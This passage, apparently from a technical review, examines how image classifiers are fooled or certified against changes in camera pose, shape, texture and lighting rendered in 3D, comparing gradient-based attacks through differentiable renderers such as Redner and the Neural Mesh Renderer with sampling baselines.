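Suppose the interval is 100 degrees wide, and the score at its right bound is 0.5 and changes by 0.05 per degree. The score contributes 0.5 to the bracket, while the derivative contributes $0.00045 \times 100 \times 0.05 \approx 0.002$, less than half a percent as much. The two contributions could be similar only once the score had dropped to about 0.002. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bound would then be moving about 0.0002 degrees per step, so it would have practically stopped.

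The black-box version relies more on slopes than the white-box version does. Its rule compares $f(b)$ with $f(B)$, the score slightly further out, which amounts to a finite difference. Apart from the width of the border, this is the white-box rule with $\beta$ equal to $\alpha$, or 0.05, so the slope gets about 56 times as much weight as in the white-box version. The black-box version calculates the slope from ordinary renders.

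Hamdi and Ghanem write that access to gradients improves the regions, but their supplement compares the methods only in pictures. In those pictures, both border methods reach the same bounds from different starting angles, whereas the naive method's bounds depend on where it starts. This is a good reason to prefer a border to a width penalty, but it doesn't show that the renderer's gradient helps, because the black-box border method did equally well.

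### The cost of growing a region

With two parameters, the region is a rectangle, and an exact step would need the scores along its whole edge. Hamdi and Ghanem approximate these scores from the region's corners, which number $2^n$ for $n$ parameters. The table gives the number of classifier runs for their 800 steps from one starting point.

| Method | Runs per step | Two parameters | Eight parameters |
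|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $2^n$ | 3,200 | 204,800 |
| Black-box border | $2^{n+1}$ | 6,400 | 409,600 |
| White-box border | $2^n$, each with a backward pass | 3,200 | 204,800 |

(Anyone reimplementing the naive method should take the two-parameter formulas from the supplement. The paper's general formula has the wrong sign on the penalty, which would make the region grow faster.)

For eight parameters, growing regions takes far fewer runs than mapping a full grid. But Hamdi and Ghanem's experiments used two parameters, where a full map took only about 4,000 runs and was more informative than growing regions from four starting points with the naive method, which took 12,800.

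The published algorithm also checks only the rectangle's corners, not its interior. A robust region is defined as having a high average score with little variation, but the algorithm never tests whether the final rectangle meets this condition. It would miss a trap in the middle unless a corner crossed the trap as the rectangle expanded.

### The robust share of the space

To compare networks, Hamdi and Ghanem divided the average area of the regions they found by the area of the whole space of azimuth and elevation. They used 3D models from ShapeNet, a large public collection, taking ten from each of ten classes, including chairs, cups, pianos and aeroplanes. Each result is an average over all the models, four fixed starting points and the three methods. The error rates in the table are for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

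| Network | Robust share of the space | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

Hamdi and Ghanem conclude that accuracy on photographs does not determine robustness to camera angle. ResNet-50's lead is weak evidence for this, because they kept a 3D model only if ResNet-50's average score on it reached 0.1, and they did not consider the other three networks' scores. Comparing Inception-v3 with AlexNet is fairer. Inception-v3 makes about half as many errors on photographs, but its robust share is no larger. The two shares differ by less than one percentage point, and the paper gives no margins of error.

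The robust share can also be much lower than the share of views that a network gets right. If a network recognises an object only in one block covering 30% of the space, a region started inside the block grows to 30%, and one started outside hardly grows at all, so random starting points would average about 9%. Several of the networks could therefore recognise far more views than the table seems to imply. The numbers are even harder to interpret because they are averaged over methods, and the naive method's regions depend on $\lambda$, which the experimenters tuned by hand.

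### Certificates for camera motion

A region grown from a few sampled scores comes with no guarantee about the views in between. Later researchers have tried to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same for every camera position in a range. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, gave what they believe is the first such certificate. They replace the classifier with a smoothed one, which averages the original's outputs over many small random camera motions. If the motions along one axis have standard deviation $\sigma$, the top label has an average probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has at most $p_B$, then the smoothed answer can't change for any shift smaller than

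$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 10$ cm, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guarantee covers 12.8 cm in each direction. The reason is that shifting the camera only shifts the cloud of random views, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. The method needs no gradient from the classifier or the renderer.

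Hu and colleagues tested this on MetaRoom, a simulated room with 20 kinds of object, viewed from 2.8 metres. They estimated the averages from 1,000 random motions per image, so each certificate holds with 99% confidence. In the test of sideways shifts of up to 5 cm, a smoothed ResNet-50 classified 86.7% of the images correctly with no shift. It classified 80.0% of the images correctly at all 100 evenly spaced test positions, and they could certify 70.8%. The share it would classify correctly at every position in the range is therefore probably between 70.8% and 80.0%. They searched for the worst positions on a grid because, they note, earlier work had found gradient attacks no better for spatial changes.

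To smooth in this way, a real robot would have to shake its camera to collect the random views, and the certificate requires a dense 3D scan of the scene. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, add the random noise to the pixels instead. They render views so close together that, at any position between two neighbours, each pixel has the colour it has in one of those two views. If neighbouring images differ little enough relative to the noise, the label can't change between them. For movements of up to 10 mm towards or away from the object, this took about 3,500 rendered views, against 10,000 for the earlier method. Certified accuracy was lower than with the earlier method, at 39.2% against 49.1%, and at 20 mm it was 30.0% against 47.5%.

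Certificates that hold with certainty have so far covered much smaller camera movements. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* describes a deterministic method for MetaRoom that needs less computation than smoothing when the range of movement is small. The MetaRoom task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses ranges such as 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees.

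Flat scenes such as road signs allow larger ranges, because a formula gives the new image directly from the old one. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use derivatives here, but not to choose a direction. They work out the steepest slope $L$ that a pixel's value $G$ can have anywhere in the range of camera positions $\kappa$, which limits the change between any two positions:

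$$|G(\kappa) - G(\kappa_0)| \le L\,|\kappa - \kappa_0|$$

If a pixel can change by at most 0.2 per degree and the sampled views are one degree apart, its value at any angle between them is within 0.1 of its value in the nearest sampled view. The Neural Mesh Renderer's hand-designed gradient could not provide such a limit on the rate of change. A pixel's colour jumps at the outline of a solid object, so no finite $L$ exists, which is partly why Durand and colleagues assume a flat surface with nothing in front of it.

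On handwritten digits, they certified 76% of the images for camera turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10. A classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible did worse, with 16% certified for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1 degree. The network might still classify an uncertified image correctly, because the limits on the pixels also allow images that no camera could take.

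These ranges are not directly comparable with the much larger regions found by Hamdi and Ghanem, where ResNet-50's average region has the area of a square 78 degrees on a side. In the certificates the camera turns on the spot, which shifts the whole image sideways, while in the maps it circles an object that stays centred.

Solid scenes are harder because surfaces hide one another. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) handle scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. They compute limits on how dark or bright each pixel can be across a range of camera positions. The depth order of the blobs can change as the camera moves, and allowing for every possible order would make the limits too wide to be useful. They instead work out, for each pair of blobs, whether one can hide the other. The method works on scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.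 In a follow-up with the same main title, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) pass these limits to a neural network to certify its answer for the whole range of views.

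## Searching for pose failures with a differentiable ray tracer

The Neural Mesh Renderer performed poorly in pose attacks, but it uses a made-up gradient at edges, and a correct one might have done better. Ray tracers, which build an image by following rays from the camera into the scene, can supply a correct gradient. In 2018, Li, Aittala and colleagues described the renderer now called Redner in *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling*. As far as they knew, it was the first to compute the derivatives of a realistic image, including shadows and reflected light, with respect to any scene parameter.

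### A pixel as an average over a small area

A basic rasterizer checks only the centre of each pixel, whereas Redner averages the colour over the pixel's whole area. If a white triangle covers the left 30% of a square pixel one unit wide, and the background is black, the pixel's colour is 0.3. If the triangle then slides right by $t$, the colour becomes $0.3 + t$ until the edge leaves the pixel. The colour no longer jumps, and its derivative with respect to $t$ is 1.

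A renderer can seldom compute such an average exactly, so it sends rays through random points in the pixel and averages what they hit. Here about 30% of the rays come back white. Automatic differentiation misses the moving edge here too, because a random point in the pixel has no chance of hitting the edge exactly. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the edge's contribution separately. In slightly simpler notation than theirs,

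$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial w} = \iint \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,dx\,dy \;+\; \int_{\text{edges}} (f_{\text{in}} - f_{\text{out}})\,v\,ds$$

where $f$ is the colour at a point in the pixel, $w$ is a scene parameter such as a pose angle, $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the colours on the two sides of an edge, and $v$ is how fast the edge moves outward as $w$ changes. In the example, the area integral is zero because both colours are flat. The edge integral is the colour difference (1) times the speed (1) times the length of edge inside the pixel (1), which gives the correct derivative.

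To estimate the edge integral, Redner picks an outline edge with probability proportional to its length on the screen, picks a random point on it, and compares the colours just to either side. If another surface hides that point, the two colours are the same and the sample adds nothing. Shadows are handled similarly, but using the outlines of objects between the lamp and the illuminated surface, as viewed from that surface. Automatic differentiation handles the area integral, which includes the effect of surface patterns moving under the pixels. The Neural Mesh Renderer ignores this effect.

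A correct gradient also misses changes that are farther away. For the white triangle two units short of a black pixel, Redner gives a gradient of zero, whereas the Neural Mesh Renderer's invented slope of 0.5 at least gives the search a direction to move in.

Approximate derivatives can also indicate image changes that don't happen. Li and colleagues rendered a flat plane close to a small fixed lamp and computed how the image changes as the plane slides right. The bright spot stays where it is because the lamp doesn't move, so the image should change only at the plane's borders. OpenDR and the Neural Mesh Renderer, both of which Li and colleagues had to modify for this test, returned non-zero derivatives around the bright spot. Both use colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so they treat variations in light as if they were painted on the plane. A pose attack that moves an object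 under fixed lighting could run into the same error.

### Noise and computing time

Redner's gradient is right on average, but any single estimate is noisy. Taking more samples per pixel reduces the noise but takes longer. One nearly noise-free gradient image of a rabbit, with 1,024 samples per pixel, took about 40 minutes on a six-core machine. Li and colleagues normally used four samples per pixel and let the noise average out over many steps of gradient descent. At that setting, a 256 × 256 image still took seconds to minutes on the processor they used. They estimated the overhead at roughly 10 to 20 times the work of rendering the image alone.

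The notes published with redner's code describe later improvements, including a version for graphics cards and a faster mode that leaves out shadows and reflected light but still handles edges correctly.

Finite differences fare much worse with a ray tracer than they did with the ordinary renderer in *Strike (with) a Pose*. That renderer always gives the same image for the same pose, so any difference between the images before and after a tiny change in pose is due to that change. Ray-traced images are noisy, and dividing the difference between two of them by a tiny change in pose magnifies the noise. Li and colleagues checked their derivatives against central differences and found agreement to within 1%. For two plain triangles, this took 16,000 samples per pixel with edge sampling and a million with finite differences. For a shadow and a teapot, it took 32,000 and ten million. An attacker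 doesn't need 1% accuracy, though, and the comparison is little evidence of how well either method would work for attacking a classifier with rough gradients.

### Edges in later ray tracers

Kato and colleagues name slow rendering and high variance as the two major drawbacks of edge sampling, because finding all the relevant edges takes many samples. One alternative moves the sample points along with the edges, so that no sample crosses an edge and automatic differentiation works again. Zhang, Roussel and Jakob, in *Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry*, found this method hard to tune. The method added noise even far from any outline, and it gave nonzero derivatives for a plain rotating sphere, whose image should not change.

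Their own method, published in 2023, starts from the rays already traced to render the image. It moves each ray sideways until it just grazes the nearest outline, then uses the results to map the important edges. Compared with an earlier edge-based method, the simpler version of this map reduced the error by an average factor of 8.1, and a finer version reduced it by a further factor of 2.7.

Mitsuba 3, a widely used research renderer, now includes this method. Mitsuba's *Projective sampling integrators* describes how the software splits the derivative into three integrals, one for smooth changes, one for edges the camera sees directly, and one for edges it sees only through shadows or reflections. The user sets the number of samples for each. In the documentation's test scene, the camera sees only the shadows of a turning ring. The reference gradient was computed by finite differences with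 about 4.3 billion samples. The new method came close to that reference with 1,024 samples per pixel, or about 34 million in all, not counting those used to build the map. Without the map, the same number of samples gave a gradient far from the reference.

Such gradients can recover a pose. In Mitsuba's tutorial *Object pose estimation*, a rabbit starts 25 degrees away from its target orientation and somewhat off-centre. Gradient descent adjusts one angle and two position coordinates. After 100 steps with images of only 64 × 64 pixels, the angle is within about 0.15 degrees of the target. This problem is much easier than the cube problem, on which most of the rasterizers failed, because the search starts near the target pose, turns the object about only one axis and compares the render with an image of the target pose.

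Noisy gradients can make even a simple search fail. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the horizontal and vertical position of a knot from one image, starting from many points. The search succeeded from far more starting points with gradients from finite differences than with the noisier gradients from a method that moves the sample points with the edges. Finite differences are a crude method, but they were practical here because the search had only two parameters.

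### Pixel attacks carried over to pose

Li and colleagues used Redner to attack the classifier VGG-16 with a street scene containing a stop sign. VGG-16 initially gave "street sign" a probability of 53%. Gradient descent changed 2,256 parameters at once, including the camera's pose, the sun's position, the sign's position and rotation, and the displacement of its vertices. After five steps the top label was "handrail", and after 23 the combined probability of "street sign" and "traffic light" was below 5%. Because all the parameters changed together, the result can't show how much the pose contributed. Li and colleagues say they do not claim that this is a robust way to attack networks.

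A fuller test came from Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*. Their recipe takes any gradient attack on pixels and applies it to the vector $\theta$ of scene parameters instead, with the chain rule carrying the slope back through Redner. The repeated version of Goodfellow and colleagues' sign step becomes

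$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\left[\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}\right]^{\!\top} \nabla_x \ell\right)$$

where $R$ is the renderer, $x$ the image, $\ell$ the classifier's loss and $\alpha$ the step size. (Jain and colleagues define $\ell$ as the raw score of the correct label. Taken literally, the formula would then make the classifier more certain, so the sign of one or the other is presumably a slip.) A second attack steps along the gradient itself and keeps the total change within a limit. The third adapts Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a small change that still produces an error.

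The test images were 3,670 renders of ShapeNet models in 12 classes, including aeroplanes, buses and helmets. Jain and colleagues retrained the last layer of ImageNet-trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks on similar renders. Each attack ran for five steps and succeeded if the network predicted any wrong label.

For comparison, they also sampled five poses per image without using gradients. If any of the five fooled the network, they kept the one with the most confident wrong answer. They drew the angles from either a wide range, up to 0.75 radians (43 degrees) in each direction, or a narrow one, up to 0.3 radians (17 degrees). Some draws were random, and others followed a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that fills a range evenly. Random draws can land close together and test nearly the same pose twice, which a Halton sequence largely avoids.

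In the main results, the gradient attacks changed the mesh's vertex positions as well as the pose, while the samplers changed only the pose. An appendix allows a fairer comparison by reporting VGG-16's accuracy when only the pose was changed. Lower accuracy means a more successful search.

| Search | Pose only | Pose and vertices |
|---|---|---|
| None (unperturbed images) | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.543 | 0.485 |
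| Repeated sign steps | 0.615 | 0.529 |
| Gradient steps with a limit | 0.741 | 0.657 |
| Random, wide range | 0.582 | – |
| Halton, wide range | 0.274 | – |
| Random, narrow range | 0.830 | – |
| Halton, narrow range | 0.757 | – |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from changing the pose. VGG-16's accuracy stayed at 0.862 or higher when the vertices alone were moved, and changing the lighting did not affect it.

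### Five draws against five gradient steps

Wide Halton sampling beat every gradient attack by a large margin, even with the vertices fixed. Wide random sampling beat two of the three gradient attacks when they, too, could change only the pose. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that Halton sampling did best but argue that it is very inefficient, because it needs five times as many trials to get one useful image.

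That count leaves out the backward passes in a gradient attack. Its five steps need five renders and five runs of the classifier, as the sampler's five tries do, but each step also needs a backward pass through both the renderer and the classifier. If Redner's overhead was close to the 10 to 20 times that Li and colleagues measured, the five steps took as long as 50 to 100 ordinary renders, compared with five for the sampler.

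There is something to the argument if one compares a finished attack with a single draw. Suppose that each Halton draw has the same chance $p$ of fooling VGG-16 on any image it had classified correctly. Then

$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{0.274}{0.986}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.23$$

A pose-only Carlini–Wagner attack fools the network on about 45% of those images, compared with 23% for a single draw, so two or three draws are enough to match it. The true number is probably lower, because some images are much easier than others and fool the network within the first draw or two.

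The gradient attacks did beat sampling from the narrow range, so whether they outperform sampling depends on which range is the fair comparison. If the step size for pose is in radians, like the samplers' ranges, the sign-step attack moved each angle by 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) at a time. Five such steps can reach exactly 0.75 radians, so the wide range would be the natural match for this attack. The attack also uses only the sign of the renderer's gradient estimate, which determines the direction each angle turns but not how far.

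Wide Halton sampling changed the images about as much as the three gradient attacks did, so greater distortion doesn't explain why it did better either. Jain and colleagues measured how different each changed image looked from the original with LPIPS, a score based on a neural network's features. Averaged over the 12 classes, the score was 0.42 for wide Halton sampling and between 0.41 and 0.44 for the gradient attacks.

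Cars account for much of Halton sampling's advantage. They make up 42% of the test images, and VGG-16 recognised only 1.7% of them after Halton sampling, compared with 35% after the Carlini–Wagner attack. With every class weighted equally, accuracy was 27% after Halton sampling and 38% after Carlini–Wagner, so the gap is smaller but Halton sampling still did more damage. VGG-16 failed on buses under almost every search. All three gradient attacks and wide random sampling reduced its accuracy on them from 96.9% to zero.

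For ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues tripled the step sizes for pose, so the sign-step attack could turn an object by up to 129 degrees, but they did not change the samplers' ranges. The sign-step attack lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.468. Wide Halton sampling lowered it further, to 0.383, although Jain and colleagues write that the sign-step attack caused the largest drop. The other two gradient attacks, at 0.612 and 0.697, were less effective than wide random sampling, at 0.520.

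The difference between the two samplers is harder to explain. Halton sampling's even spacing should help a little with five draws, but in the wide range it left VGG-16 with less than half the accuracy that random sampling did. In the narrow range on ResNet-50, random sampling was slightly better. The appendix describes the random baseline in the same words as the Halton one, even calling it "Halton sampling", so it's not certain how Jain and colleagues drew the random poses. This doesn't affect the Halton results, which are enough to weaken the case for using gradients here.

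### Retraining, transfer and human viewers

Jain and colleagues next replaced half of the training images with images from one of the attacks and retrained VGG-16. Its accuracy on attack images made for the original network rose from 0.485–0.657 to 0.907–0.959, while its accuracy on unperturbed images fell by less than one percentage point. They also ran a harder test, with new attacks aimed at the retrained networks. On a subset of 232 images, VGG-16's accuracy was still far higher than the original network's, at 0.797 to 0.918 depending on which attacks were used for training and testing.

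ResNet-50 gained less. After retraining on images from the sign-step attack, it scored only 0.331 against new limited-gradient attacks, while the original ResNet-50 had scored 0.612 against that attack on the full test set. So the claim that training against one attack helps against all of them holds for VGG-16 but not for ResNet-50.

Jain and colleagues do not report retraining a network on Halton or random images, which would have been the obvious control. The gains may come simply from showing the network more poses, in which case sampling that takes little compute would work as well. They did score each set of images by "information worth", which measures how mixed up the classifier's answers become and gives less weight to images that look very different from the original. Wide Halton sampling scored highest on VGG-16 by this measure too, at 1.11 against 0.96 for the best gradient attack.

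The attack images also transferred between networks. Those made against VGG-16 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to between 0.588 and 0.716. Sign-step images made against ResNet-50 lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 0.509, slightly below the 0.529 from the same attack aimed at VGG-16. An attack normally works best against the network whose gradients it used. The most likely reason for the exception is that the ResNet-50 attack took steps three times as large. If so, how far the object turns matters more for fooling the networks than the exact direction given by the gradient.

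In an online survey, 30 participants each looked at 15 of the images and named the object correctly 98% of the time, so ambiguous views can't explain why VGG-16 lost half its accuracy. The participants also compared each image with the original and rated its realism 6.35 out of 10 on average.

### Cars in a street scene

Jain and colleagues also attacked SqueezeDet, a network that finds cars in street scenes, using 3D-SDN instead of a ray tracer. 3D-SDN breaks an existing picture down into a description of each object, lets the attacker edit the description, and has a neural network redraw the picture. The derivatives pass through that network. SqueezeDet's mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, was 99.4 out of 100 before the attack. Turning or shifting the cars alone barely changed the score, but doing both lowered it to 82, and deforming them as well lowered it to 65.9.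 Participants rated these images less realistic, at 4.74 out of 10, which Jain and colleagues attributed to poor rendering. They did not compare this attack with random changes.

### Searching Redner's scenes without its gradients

Tzu-Mao Li, Redner's lead author, is one of five co-authors on a later paper whose attack does not use the renderer's gradients, *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021). The team rendered ShapeNet objects with Redner and searched for small changes in camera or lighting that would make a network fail. They report that gradient descent through the renderer "struggled" to find errors, which they attribute to the small number of parameters (ten for the camera), but they give no figures for these attempts.

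Their account fits the evidence from the cube and the knot. Having few parameters leaves fewer ways out of a local minimum, even though it doesn't make the gradient less accurate. Redner's edge derivatives are correct on average, so a made-up gradient can't have been the problem this time, though noise may have been.

Madan and colleagues switched to CMA-ES, a search method that needs only the classifier's output. It samples camera settings from a normal distribution centred on the starting view and ranks them by how little probability the classifier gives the correct label. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour the best settings, and repeats the process up to 15 times. Starting from views that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly, the search found an error 71% of the time, with an average change of only 1.83% of the camera's range. Against ViT, a transformer network, it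 succeeded 85% of the time with an average change of 1.34%.

Unfamiliar poses can't explain these failures, because Madan and colleagues trained the networks on half a million renders drawn from the same range of cameras and lights. But the ResNet-18 classified only 75% of such images correctly, so there was probably always an error nearby. They don't say how often random sampling around the starting view would have found one.

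## Attacks on shape, texture and lighting

Renderer gradients have worked much better in attacks that change an object's surface or lighting than in attacks that change its pose. The clearest case is *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which used the same renderer as *Strike (with) a Pose*, the Neural Mesh Renderer, and one of the same classifiers. *MeshAdv* moved a mesh's vertices or recoloured its faces until a classifier gave the object a wrong label chosen in advance.

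### The attack in MeshAdv

The 3D models were single-coloured objects from seven classes, including aeroplanes, bicycles and sofas. Xiao and colleagues drew random camera and lighting settings, and kept those in which Inception-v3 and a second ImageNet classifier, DenseNet, both recognised the unaltered object. They held these settings fixed during the attack. Each class had 72 settings and six wrong labels to target, giving 3,024 attacks for each network and each kind of change.

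Each attack minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$$

The first is the cross-entropy loss for the target label. (The published formula lacks the minus sign it needs, presumably a slip.) The second keeps the change inconspicuous. For shape, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_i \sum_{q \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q \rVert^2$$

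where $\Delta v_i$ is the displacement of vertex $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of vertices joined to it. A single spike is expensive, because it differs from all its neighbours, while a broad bulge is cheap. For texture, the second term penalises colour differences between neighbouring pixels of the rendered image. Xiao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by binary search, in five rounds of 1,000 iterations each.

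Against Inception-v3, the attack produced the target label 99.8% of the time by changing the shape and 100% of the time by changing the colours. Even for the hardest target labels, the rate was at least 98.6% on both networks. The colour changes against Inception-v3 averaged about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly three of the 255 levels in an ordinary image. The paper measures shape changes by the smoothness term, which would be zero if the whole object slid sideways, so its figures for shape don't show how far the vertices moved.

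In *Strike (with) a Pose*, the same renderer's gradients produced the target label in only 32% of attacks on Inception-v3. The gradients probably came from the same straight-line rule, since Xiao and colleagues used the first PyTorch port. But the comparison is loose because the objects and target labels differed, and each MeshAdv attack had up to 5,000 iterations, compared with 100 for each pose attack. The number of iterations matters for shape. When Jain and colleagues moved only the vertices, using Redner's more accurate gradients but only five steps, VGG-16 still recognised at least 86% of the images.

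### Shading carries the signal

The renderer computes derivatives for shading and texture without approximation, but uses approximate derivatives at edges. A texture attack therefore does not use the approximation. A shape attack does, but may not need it, because moving a vertex also tilts the faces around it and changes how much light they catch. Xiao and colleagues found that vertices moved most where the surface was sharply curved and close to the camera, which they attribute to changes in the directions of the faces.

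Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, went further and left the outline out of the derivative altogether. (This Liu is not the lead author of *Soft Rasterizer*.) They argue that for a tiny enough movement, no surface becomes hidden or comes into view, so only the shading changes. Their renderer computes the gradient for vertex $v$ through the face directions alone:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial n}\,\frac{\partial n}{\partial v}, \qquad \frac{\partial n}{\partial v} = \frac{h\,n^{\top}}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

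Here $n$ is the direction the face points in, and $h$ is the shortest vector from the opposite edge of the triangle to the vertex. A smaller triangle tilts more for a given movement of the vertex.

An attacker can change thousands of pixels by useful amounts by moving a mesh's vertices slightly, while hardly any pixel switches from object to background. Suppose a white object two units across spans 200 pixels, and a triangle on it has a height of 0.04 units. Moving one corner outward by 0.002 units tilts the face by $0.002/0.04 = 0.05$ radians, or 2.9 degrees. If the light had been striking the face at 45 degrees, its brightness could fall from 0.707 to 0.671, about nine levels out of 255. The same movement shifts an outline by at most a fifth of a pixel.

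A pose gradient also contains this shading signal, but changing one angle turns every face at once. An attacker can darken some pixels and brighten their neighbours by moving vertices, but usually not by turning the object.

Liu and colleagues first subdivided their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices to give the attack more freedom. An attack usually took fewer than ten iterations and a few seconds. Their renderer handled more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR ran out of memory above 3,500.

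They also compared changes guided by their gradients with random changes, limiting both to 0.002 for each vertex coordinate and 0.1 for each lighting value. The gradient-guided changes fooled the classifier more often in both cases. In the pose experiments, random changes usually fooled it more often.

### Changing the light

Liu and colleagues describe the light arriving from all directions with spherical harmonics, a set of standard patterns on a sphere. They play the same part there as sine waves do in describing a sound, with broad patterns first and finer ones later. For a matte surface of colour $\rho$ facing direction $n$, the brightness is

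$$R = \rho \sum_{l=0}^{6}\sum_{m=-l}^{l} U_{lm}\,\sqrt{\frac{4\pi}{2l+1}}\;G_l\,Y_{lm}(n)$$

where $Y_{lm}$ are the patterns, $U_{lm}$ are the amounts of each pattern, which the attacker adjusts, and $G_l$ accounts for the way a matte surface averages the light from the half of the sphere it faces. Brightness is a weighted sum of the $U_{lm}$, so each derivative is simply the weight. No edge moves, and there is nothing to approximate.

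There are 49 amounts for each of the three colour channels, or 147 numbers. $G_l$ is zero for $l = 3$ and $l = 5$, which removes 18 of the 49 in each channel and leaves 93 numbers that can affect the image. Changing these was enough to make a classifier classify a T-shirt as a miniskirt. When Liu and colleagues restricted the light to realistic daylight, only three numbers remained, two for the sun's position and one for haze. They still found successful attacks, but report that having so few parameters made the search harder.

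Their training experiment included renders under random lighting as a control, which Jain and colleagues' experiment lacked. They trained networks on small photographs of 100 kinds of object, then tested them on 500 real photographs of oranges under coloured patterns from a projector. Average accuracy was 4.6% with ordinary training, 40.4% after they added 100 renders under random lighting, and 65.8% when the gradient attack chose the lighting instead. Random lighting accounted for most of the gain, and the attack added another 25 points. The test covered only oranges in a laboratory.

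### One view at a time

A shape tuned to fool the network from one camera position may not fool it from another. Liu and colleagues attacked either one or five views of an object and tested the results on unseen views. The new lighting fooled the network in 29.4% of unseen views after an attack on one view, and in 64.2% after an attack on five. For new shapes, the rates were 0.6% and 3.6%. Lighting changes how the object looks from every side, while the tiny dents in a new shape are fitted to the pixels of particular images.

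Xiao and colleagues had more success with shape attacks by keeping the camera within a narrower range. The table gives their targeted success rate on 20 unseen views.

| Views used in the attack | Range of 15° | Range of 35° | Range of 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Using more views raised the success rate in every column, but wide gaps between the views are only part of the problem. Five views across 15 degrees and 15 views across 60 degrees are about equally dense, at one every three or four degrees, but the success rates are 67% and 48%. Apparently, it is hard to find one shape that works from very different views.

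### People, detectors and another renderer

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the altered objects remained recognisable by showing images to 49 people for two seconds each and asking them to choose between the true label and the target label. Participants chose the true label in 99.3% of 3,820 answers. This is good evidence that a bicycle misclassified as a sofa still looks like a bicycle to people, though they could choose the true label and still notice something odd about its surface.

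The attack also worked on YOLOv3. The loss here is the highest probability assigned to the object the attacker wants to hide, across all boxes. Xiao and colleagues placed a model rabbit on a desk in a rendered room and changed the rabbit's shape until the detector no longer reported the desk. A mesh added to a street photograph similarly hid a real dog or bicycle from the detector. These are single examples without success rates.

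They then used Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer that had no gradients at the time, to re-render the meshes that had fooled a classifier. With the same camera and lights, the new images fooled DenseNet 59.8% of the time and Inception-v3 60.9% of the time, counting any wrong label as a success. On Inception-v3, the rate ranged from 32% to 83% depending on the target label, with "chair" the lowest and "bicycle" the highest. The classifiers rarely gave the new images the chosen label. An attack's ability to cause some error seems to survive small differences in shading better than its ability to produce a particular label.

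Even the 60% figure may somewhat overstate the attack's success. Xiao and colleagues chose original meshes that were recognisable when rendered with the Neural Mesh Renderer, so Mitsuba's rendering alone may have caused some of the errors.

For targeted attacks on a Mitsuba scene with unknown settings, they first adjusted the camera in the Neural Mesh Renderer until the object's silhouette matched the one in the Mitsuba image, then fitted five directional lights and an ambient light. They attacked the mesh under these estimated settings, adding small random changes to the camera and lights so that the attack would tolerate errors in the estimates, and put the mesh back into the original scene. The classifier labelled an altered airliner a "hammerhead", and an altered rabbit kept the detector from finding a chair. The first step, a gradient search for a camera position, evidently worked well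 enough in these two scenes, but its loss compared silhouettes, which is much closer to the task Kato and colleagues had designed the renderer for.

### Surfaces by gradient, rotation by finite differences

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a differentiable renderer that let them adjust the direction of the surface at each pixel, the light from each direction, and the numbers that describe how the material reflects light, with the camera and the object's pose fixed. This renderer could not handle rotation or translation, so they also used Blender, a free 3D program, and estimated gradients by central finite differences over 14 parameters that set the lighting and the object's colour, position and rotation.

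| What changed | Source of gradient | Success on AlexNet | Success on ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface directions | Differentiable renderer | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Light | Differentiable renderer | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | Differentiable renderer | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| All three of these | Differentiable renderer | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Colour, position, rotation, lighting | Finite differences in Blender | 13.7% | 5.9% |

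In the last two rows, the parameters, the images and the number of steps changed along with the source of the gradient, so these rows don't show that renderer gradients work better than finite differences. On ResNet-34, attacking the material with an exact gradient was less successful than attacking the 14 Blender parameters with finite differences.

The low success rate in Blender is more likely due to the loss Zeng and colleagues used. They wanted changes too small to see, so the loss penalised every difference between the new image and the old one. A rotation large enough to confuse a classifier changes many pixels and so incurs a heavy penalty. *Strike (with) a Pose* set no such limit, and finite differences produced the target label 92% of the time.

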